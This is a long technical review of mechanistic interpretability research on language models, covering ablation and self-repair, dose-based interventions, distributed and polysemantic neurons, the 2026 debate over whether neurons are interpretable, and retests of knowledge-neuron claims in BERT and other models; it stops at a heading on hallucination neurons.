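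Checking every subset of n neurons takes about 2ⁿ tests, so the search for degenerate neurons covered only pairs and would miss larger groups. For 20 neurons, this reduces about a million subsets to 190 pairs. Every neuron that mattered on its own was discarded first, and the remaining neurons were then suppressed two at a time. Degenerate pairs appeared in two multilingual models and also in BERT and GPT-2, so they don't just reflect separate copies of a fact in different languages.

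The definition can also label independent neurons as degenerate. If two neurons each lower the probability by exactly T_low and their effects add, the pair lowers it by twice T_low, so T_high must be at least that large. Even that isn't enough, because probability doesn't change linearly with the logits. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 6 in logits, and two unrelated neurons each contribute 2 to that lead. Suppressing one lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, while suppressing both lowers it to 88.1%. The joint effect is more than seven times the single one, although neither neuron backs up the other. Repeating the test with logit differences would separate real overlap from this effect of the probability scale.

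### Ablation as a dose

All these studies compare an intact model with an ablated one. These two conditions alone can't show whether a component switches on only when another is removed or responds in proportion to the strength of the ablation. To find out, Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026).

They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the tokens for the correct answer minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong answer.

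Let a neuron's activation be a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher fixes the activation at v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. For a neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the doses are:

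| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 (average over the dataset) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron well past its value for "false" on the true statement and doubles its usual "false" signal on the false statement, so it doesn't remove the neuron's signal.

Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 here, but not for every pair. If the activations were 4.2 and 3.8, the same average of 3.5 would give a dose of −2.5 on the true statement, because calculating the dose means dividing by the contrast, which is small for this pair. In the four models, mean ablation gave doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Resampling from similar statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement is true or false. With all these methods, the dose depends on the data rather than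 on the researcher's choice.

Ahmad and colleagues identified one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models as carrying the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They added the score on true statements to the score on their false partners. Replacing these "core" neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the sum by between 52.7% and 56.6%. In Gemma, it fell from 9.50 to 4.38.

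The claim that the core carries more than half of the verdict depends on how Ahmad and colleagues calculate its share. Turning a true statement into a false one moves Gemma's preference for "true" over "false" by 9.50. Changing only the core moves it by about 2.56 on each statement, and the published share adds the shifts from both statements. By the definition of an indirect effect in the first section, the core mediates 26% to 28% of the total effect in these models, which is still a large share for one or two neurons. This explains why the models they checked still gave the right verdict, on average, after the swap.

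They then examined 81 later "directions" that the core could influence. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. They had chosen the directions from the weights alone, because each promotes or suppresses words to do with truth or falsehood. At each dose of the core, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the score fell. This fall is the direction's contribution, E. For doses between −1 and 1, it roughly followed a straight line:

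E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is a direction's contribution at the midpoint, where the core supplies no information about the verdict. The slope γ describes how that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction is called a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it works against the signal.

In a Qwen neuron on true statements, for instance, own is −1.78 and γ is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.94 in an ordinary run, so the neuron pushes against the correct verdict, and −1.78 at a dose of 0. A researcher doing an ablation study would measure an improvement of 1.16 and might call it repair, but the neuron's contribution has only moved along a line that also describes its normal behaviour.

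Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes that reliably differed from zero. To test whether the relationships were also straight, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slightly curved lines predicted the results better, so the straight line is an approximation.

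The same method gave similar results for the Mary and John circuit. With two of the name movers as the core, seven of the ten later heads in the circuit each followed a line with a negative slope. Head 10.7, which suppresses copying, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is explained entirely by a response already present in the intact model, whereas Rushing and Nanda, like McDougall and colleagues, thought it had several explanations.

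The straight lines are good evidence against a simple switch, at least for the directions tested. A component that responded only once the core's signal had disappeared would give a flat line followed by a rise. Gong and colleagues also found a graded response in GPT-2 small, where the backups contributed more with each name mover removed. The dose account may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because each resampled output delivers a different dose, but nobody has yet tested this on their data.

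However, a negative slope doesn't distinguish an opponent from a backup. As the core's signal weakens, an opponent's contribution might rise from −3 to −1 and a backup's from 0.1 to 0.5. Both give a negative slope, although the opponent was working against the answer and the backup was slightly supporting it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small already supported the right name before the ablation, so some of them may be backups that respond gradually.

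Normalisation's contribution to self-repair seems to depend on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked. But they swapped one natural activation for another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, whereas removing whole heads often does. Their result is therefore compatible with the one from removing heads.

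The evidence for a linear response comes from one task with a one-word answer and one circuit in a small model. The response flattens beyond doses of −1. The directions in the main task all have recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. Ahmad and colleagues also state that their results do not rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in ordinary runs and becomes active only after an ablation. Their results support the view that much of self-repair is a graded response already built into the weights, but not that all of it is.

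### Ways to find what a single ablation misses

The check that takes the least compute is to compare each head's direct effect with the result of ablating it. One run gives the direct effect of every head, and a large direct effect with a small drop in the score after ablation suggests self-repair. This doesn't help with heads at earlier words, which have no direct effect. A large direct effect can also overstate a head's importance, because an opposing component may cancel most of it in every ordinary run. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, which removes one source of self-repair.

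Removing components together directly tests for duplicates and backups. The interaction between two components is the drop from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. It is 0 when the components contribute independently to a logit difference. In the backup pair, the separate drops are 0 and the joint drop is 4, so the interaction is 4. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

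The difficulty is the number of combinations. The table shows how many runs each method needs per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, not counting the intact run that ablations need for comparison.

| Method | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of every head | 1 |
| Each head alone | 144 |
| Ten heads in sequence, retesting the rest each time | 1,395 |
| Every pair | 10,296 |
| Every group of three | 487,344 |

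Testing every pair of heads isn't enough for the name movers, because the backups respond fully only after three heads are ablated. A group of 11 heads has 2,036 interaction terms between two or more members. Sequential ablation takes much less computation. It ablates the head whose loss does the most damage, tests the rest again and repeats. But its result depends on the order of removal, and it can remove the wrong head first if every important head has a backup.

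*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions also affect tests of single components. For one component, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. In the backup pair, denoising gives 4 and noising gives 0, so the interaction is −4. Running both tests therefore reveals a hidden mediator without a search through combinations. In GPT-2 small, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15. Closely matched prompts reduce the interaction, which also makes it harder to detect.

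Gong and colleagues designed a search for backups that starts from a known primary set, such as the three name movers. They measure how much each other head's removal changes the model's output, first with the primary set in place and then without it. A head's score is the increase between the two:

score = effect of removing the head after the primary set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

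Subtracting the second term filters out heads that matter in both conditions. The search takes 284 runs per prompt for the remaining 141 heads. The search ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and measuring effects only after the removal did so 75.8% of the time.

As a control, they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The documented backups then ranked no higher than chance (40%, with a wide margin of error), so the method doesn't just find heads that matter in any damaged model. They also tested whether the top eight heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they held those eight heads at their original outputs so the heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads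 instead, although the random result varied widely.

The evidence for the method is weaker outside this circuit. On 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random ones, but adding the next-strongest induction heads worked better than its selections in three of the eight. The search also has to start from a correct primary set. If a researcher starts with only one of the three name movers, the other two can still perform most of the function, so the backups may respond less.

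The heads this search finds are important in a damaged model, but they may not be active in ordinary runs. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly active in ordinary runs, since about a third of the contribution they make after ablation is already present before it.

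## Behaviours spread over many neurons

Removing a neuron can have little effect even when nothing compensates for the loss, because the signal may be spread over many neurons that each hold a small share. In this distributed encoding, no component could produce the behaviour alone, whereas any member of a redundant set could. Ablating one component causes a small drop in performance in both cases, so to distinguish them researchers have to remove increasing numbers of components and measure how performance falls.

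### How the damage grows

Suppose 20 neurons together give the right answer a lead of 10 logits over its only rival. They could do this in at least three ways:

- Distributed: each neuron adds 0.5.
- Redundant: each neuron supplies a signal of 10, and the lead equals the largest signal left.
- Concentrated: three neurons add 3 each, and the other 17 share the remaining 1.

A damage curve plots the score against the number of components removed. The table gives the remaining lead when the strongest neurons go first.

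| Neurons removed | Distributed | Redundant | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distributed curve is a straight line, while the redundant curve stays flat and then drops sharply. Keeping a single neuron and removing the other 19 distinguishes them just as clearly, since the lead is then 0.5 in the distributed case and 10 in the redundant case.

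Measuring probability or accuracy can hide this difference. Removing half of the distributed neurons barely changes the probability of the right answer, because a lead of 5 still gives it 99.3%. The probability falls to 92% after 15 removals and 62% after 19. Accuracy stays perfect until the last neuron is removed, so it doesn't distinguish the distributed code from the redundant one.

Removing the top-ranked neurons first also makes the curve start steeply and then flatten, even when the behaviour is not concentrated in a few neurons. If the contributions of many neurons are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the top 15% account for 28% of the total, compared with 90% in the last column, and the top half account for 75%.

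The usual evidence that a few neurons matter is a sharp early drop in the score followed by a plateau. The drop shows that the model needs a small set of neurons, but the set may not be specific to the behaviour. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of neurons can severely impair a model's general language abilities, and removing such neurons would cause a steep drop on almost any task. If the plateau is at chance level, the score can't fall further, so later removals reveal nothing. If it is above chance, something outside the list of neurons, such as attention heads or backups, accounts for the remaining score. The horizontal axis may also count neurons per layer rather than in total. In the study of emotions in Llama-3.2-3B, the score levelled off after two to four neurons per layer, which is 56 to 112 neurons over 28 layers.

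If a group is small, researchers can test every subset, so the results don't depend on the order in which neurons are removed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups it calls communities. Each test keeps a subset of the community, plus some neurons that are always on, and switches off the rest. In one community of six, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions was 4.56 with none of the six kept and 0.06 with all of them. Keeping just one lowered it to 0.68, achieving 86% of the improvement from keeping all six. Although the group was necessary, its individual members may not all be. For three other communities of seven to nine neurons, the tests used only prompts on which the community had already proved necessary and sufficient, so those results may not hold for the behaviour in general.

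Researchers also divide the joint effect of several removals by the sum of their separate effects. This ratio is 1 for the distributed neurons in the table, far above 1 for backups, and below 1 when either removal alone breaks the computation, as with two steps in a chain. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ratios of 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data from cells, and interprets them as redundancy. Ratios below 1 mean that the features overlap in the damage they cause, not that they can replace one another. The reported ratios are also close to 1/√2 (0.71) and 1/√3 (0.58), the values that unrelated effects would give if they were vectors at right angles and the size of an effect were the length of its vector.

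Counting independent signals is another way to distinguish redundant copies from a distributed code, in which each neuron carries only a share. Copies of one signal rise and fall together, so a single direction captures them all, while a distributed code needs many directions. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) applies this test to a specially built transformer whose units each combine two named conditions. Removing one unit had almost no effect in any layer, although the units mattered together. The effective number of independent directions rose with depth, so the early layers looked redundant and the late ones distributed. One late concept, the boundary between clauses or sentences, was spread over 21 units, none of which could reproduce it alone.

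### Neurons with several roles

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out an influential explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other, which is tolerable as long as few are present at once.

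Two neurons can hold three features. Let A, B and C correspond to the activation vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's vector. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a threshold at zero removes the false readings for B and C. If A and B occur together, the result for each is only 0.5.

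A researcher now intervenes on the first neuron. The table shows how strongly each feature reads when it is the only one present.

| Feature present | Intact | Neuron set to 0 | Neuron doubled | 1 added to neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Removing the neuron abolishes A and boosting it doubles A, so someone who tested only A might call it "the A neuron". But removing it also weakens B and C by a quarter. Doubling its activation strengthens B and C, while adding to it halves them. On an input that contains only B, adding 1 also raises the reading for A from −0.5 to 0.5, so later layers receive a signal for something that isn't there. A real neuron may have small roles in many features. Each unrelated task could then seem "largely unaffected", as premise 4 requires, even if the total damage across tasks is large.

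A neuron can have several roles without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. For example, two features could lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the space of two neurons. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere. But each neuron still responds to both features, so ablating either neuron damages both.

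Ablating neurons to remove one behaviour can damage others, even when every neuron has one clear role. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, explains that a network can represent something by combining meaningful parts, which it calls composition and distinguishes from superposition. If a "red" neuron and a "car" neuron together represent a red car, removing the "red" neuron will also affect how the network represents red flowers.

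### The dispute of 2026

How much these problems matter depends on how mixed real neurons are. For several years, most researchers assumed that neurons were usually mixed and instead studied learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project he had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

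Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged that assumption with a test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 others, using mean ablation and the logit difference. They ran the test in both directions:

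faithfulness = (score with only the circuit kept − score with all neurons ablated) / (intact score − score with all neurons ablated)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with all neurons ablated) / (intact score − score with all neurons ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness test is simpler than the earlier one, which compares the circuit with the model after many different removals. A circuit of about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the model's 458,752, came close to both values, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. If neurons outside the circuit could have taken over its role, completeness would have been higher, so the low value suggests little redundancy.

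Much of the gain came from choosing better units. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of those entries as neurons. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' write vectors, so the same computation can look sparse in one set of units and widely distributed in another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues mean-ablated the 1% of residual-stream entries most closely linked to each point of grammar. Accuracy fell by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random entries. This small gap suggests that grammatical information is spread widely over residual-stream entries, but the model's neurons could still be more specialised.

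The verb test is limited evidence of mediation. It intervened only on MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working, including any that carry the subject's number to the verb. The sentences also followed simple templates. For a harder question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. These results are good evidence that some neurons have interpretable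 effects, but they don't show what the other 234 neurons contribute.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent mixing of functions to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

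Cammarata also reinterprets the example that first made superposition persuasive. In an image-recognition network, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an older image network, finding that neurons are a poor basis because its representations are distributed.

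In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published the technical companion. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's expert-neuron activations raised loss by 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function. An AI judge given a short description of a neuron could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. This is a harder test because it checks the description against what the model uses. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

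Even if Cammarata is right that neurons have single jobs, many neurons can share the same job. If a hundred neurons each respond only to Texas, each is readable but none is essential. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found a similar pattern for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they were still readable.

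Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts on different inputs. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author gives one coherent output, but ablating it would affect both facts. In their second article, they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which would make sense if each neuron holds only part of the relevant information.

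### Objections to the evidence

The sharpest criticism is that Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire left some neurons out of their count. Their test model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. One further block, the shared expert, runs on every token, and they left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure implies.

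The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only tokens about cooking has little chance to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found neurons in mixture-of-experts models to be significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, whereas Cammarata found the two types roughly similar. Until someone settles this disagreement, a result on expert neurons is weak evidence about dense models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an automated test of how well descriptions fit neurons gave 0.605 for an ordinary dense model, where guessing gives 0.5, and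 0.866 for a model with the same loss trained to use only a few neurons at a time.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents Goodfire's results are based on and lists kinds that might be harder to interpret, including gibberish, jailbreaks and new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. The behaviours that safety researchers most want to explain often occur on such text. The objection identifies a gap in the evidence but does not show that neuron-based explanations fail on these kinds of text.

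Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, ablating a neuron would cause less collateral damage than the toy example suggests. Boosting a neuron would still have mixed effects, because even a neuron with one clear role adds its write vector to a residual stream where many features' directions overlap.

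### From few active neurons to few mediators

Goodfire's result doesn't show that few neurons mediate each behaviour, even if few are active on each token. A small share of neurons can also be a large number. Keeping 7.8% means keeping 320 expert neurons in every layer, so a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 on one token, and inneratom-ai finds that the number needed grows with model size even as the share shrinks. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. The effect is strong, but 1.1% is 5,228 neurons, or about 163 per layer. A changed category also isn't necessarily an error, because many sentences can continue with either a noun or an adjective.

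The active neurons can also differ from one token to the next. If each prompt used 200 random neurons out of 458,752, then 1,000 prompts would involve about 162,000 of them, more than a third. The sets that prompts actually use overlap more than random ones, but Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across examples of the same task. A short list of neurons may therefore not cover a behaviour, even if each run uses only a small fraction of them.

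Even if average loss rises only slightly, the model could have completely lost a particular behaviour, such as one that depends on weak activations. Suppose the average loss is 2 nats per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats, making the right token about 330 times less probable.

Finally, strong activity does not show that a neuron mediates a behaviour, because a neuron that fires equally strongly whether or not the prompt calls for the behaviour will still pass Goodfire's cut. Inferring mediation requires a fixed set of neurons whose activity changes with the relevant detail of the input, and which passes both the removal test and the keep-only test on new prompts. The roughly 200 neurons for verb agreement come closest, because Arora and colleagues selected them by how changes between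 singular and plural sentences affected the score, then tested the same set on held-out sentences. That result came from testing one behaviour directly and could not have been predicted from the number of neurons active on each token.

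## Knowledge neurons and hallucination neurons: two claims retested

Arora and colleagues traced verb agreement to about 200 neurons, but two better-known claims involve even fewer. One is that a model's recall of each fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons". The other is that a tiny share of neurons leads a model to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. In both cases, the original researchers removed and boosted the neurons, and other groups later retested the claims.

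### About four neurons for each fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied how BERT fills the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth, with about nine wordings for each relation. For each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons, they calculated an attribution score at the blank. The score adds up how the right answer's probability P changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value w:

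score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

They define the score as the integral, and the last step is ordinary calculus. A neuron's score is therefore the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone, apart from a small error from approximating the integral in 20 steps. If the probability is 0.40 normally and 0.34 without the neuron, the score is 0.06. They kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that did not recur across most wordings of the fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact.

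Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.5 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. Dai and colleagues also tested neurons chosen by high activation instead of attribution. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

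Premise 1, that removing the neurons weakens the behaviour, holds here partly by construction, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The test also shows that the effects persist when several neurons are removed at once. Testing premise 2, that boosting the neurons strengthens the behaviour, adds little evidence. If later layers respond roughly linearly, doubling an activation changes the output about as much as zeroing it, in the opposite direction, and the two average effects are almost the same size.

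The evidence for premise 3 is weaker because the knowledge neurons were compared with the most active neurons, not with random neurons from the same layers. The most active neurons are a poor substitute for random ones because they fire on nearly everything. Two facts with different relations shared about half of these comparison neurons (1.92 of 3.96) but almost none of their knowledge neurons (0.09 of 4.13).

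Dai and colleagues did use random neurons as a control in an experiment on rewriting facts. They edited the write vectors of a fact's neurons by subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. However, changing a write vector has an effect only if the neuron is active, and a random neuron is probably almost silent on a given prompt. The most active neurons would have been a stricter control.

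To test premise 4, the researchers tried to erase four whole relations by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons per relation to zero. Perplexity, which rises as the model gives the right answers less probability, increased by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on the others. This is good evidence of specificity, although the figure for the other relations is an average and could hide a large increase on one of them.

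Another test checked whether the neurons are active when a fact comes up in text from the web. In sentences containing both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. In sentences containing only the first half, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.019. This is some evidence that the model uses these neurons when processing ordinary text, which ablation alone can't provide. But the blank replaced a name in the first set of sentences and a random word in the second, so neurons that respond whenever the missing word is a name could produce the same gap.

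### The same search applied to grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search to look for neurons that handle grammatical number. BERT had to choose between singular words ("this" or "that") and plural ones ("these" or "those") in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The search found one neuron for most of the singular cases and another for all the plural ones.

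Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, and had little effect on words that go with either. Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect. This is close to a double dissociation, so premises 1 and 4 seem to hold for grammatical number about as well as they do for facts. Niu and colleagues found the number neurons in a separate search and did not show that removing a fact's neurons harms grammar, so the result isn't evidence that knowledge neurons lack specificity.

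They object to the further conclusion that these neurons store knowledge. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is correct before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before plural ones. They conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of a rule or a fact.

They also point out that the edits rarely change the model's answer. Zeroing number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation of two other models, in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. The grammar result is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because BERT made the right choice at least 97% of the time before the edit. Premise 1 requires only that removal weaken the behaviour, so the two groups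 could agree on the measurements and still disagree about how large an effect should count.

Another of their tests used ROME, which edits one MLP layer's weights. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it say people with a toothache go to a lawyer, it still said people with "tooth pain" go to a dentist. Niu and colleagues argue that a change to real knowledge would carry over to such rewordings. The toothache example is better evidence, because a model could store the two directions of the capital fact separately, and then changing one should not change the other.

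*Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons, which raises a problem for the set S itself. It proposes that the neurons depend on how the prompt asks for the fact, and that attention helps select them. If so, Dai and colleagues' requirement that neurons recur across wordings would discard some of the neurons that matter for each wording.

In a small retest on another model, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, so they were not specific to one fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, the opposite of the original result. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust signals from attention rather than store facts.

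The increase is puzzling, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive attribution score should lower the probability. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons interact strongly when removed together. The test also covered only one layer and removed about five times as many neurons per prompt as Dai and colleagues did. Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion applies to BERT.

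### The best case for knowledge neurons

In a LessWrong discussion of the first version of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, one commenter objected that removing the neurons had cut the right answer's probability by only 40%, and saw no evidence that the neurons lacked other roles. Another participant replied that finding even the first 40% of where a model stores a fact would be progress. This is a fair defence of the experiment, since neurons can mediate an effect while carrying only part of it, and some of the rest may lie in "degenerate" neurons that matter only together. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that the fact is stored only in the neurons that were removed.

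Some researchers still accept a version of the storage claim. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the studies that locate and edit facts as "strong empirical evidence" that MLPs are where models store them. That claim is about whole MLP layers, so it could be true even if no small group of neurons holds a given fact. But the editing studies are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because Hase and colleagues found that editing worked almost as well in layers where localisation did not find the fact.

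The best recent evidence that single neurons hold knowledge concerns people and places, not individual facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for one "entity cell" for each of 200 well-known entities. They ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they fired at the end of a name, across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". This ranking uses only activations, so it doesn't select neurons for the effect that the later ablation measures.

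In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.123, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance with unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression caused a substantial loss specific to the entity for 131 of the 200 entities. These results support premises 1 and 4, but multiplying by −3 is much harsher than removal because it subtracts four times the neuron's normal contribution.

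Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X", set X's internal state to an average for entities, and activated one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present.

| Intervention at "X" | Right answer among the top five next tokens |
|---|---|
| Average state only | 1.8% |
| Average state plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average state plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

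Another entity's neuron is a good control for premise 3 because it also represents an entity and received the same kind of boost. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the 63.3% may be somewhat too high, because they chose the best strength for each entity. They also tested only neurons that had passed the suppression test, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

These results support a narrower claim than the original one. The Obama neuron affects recall of many facts about him, so it seems to signal who the question is about, and other components must supply his wife's name or birthplace. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the entity neurons were in the first six layers, whereas Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's last layers. The findings are compatible because the Qwen search covered the name in the question, while the BERT search covered the blank where the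 answer goes.

### From detecting hallucinations to causing them

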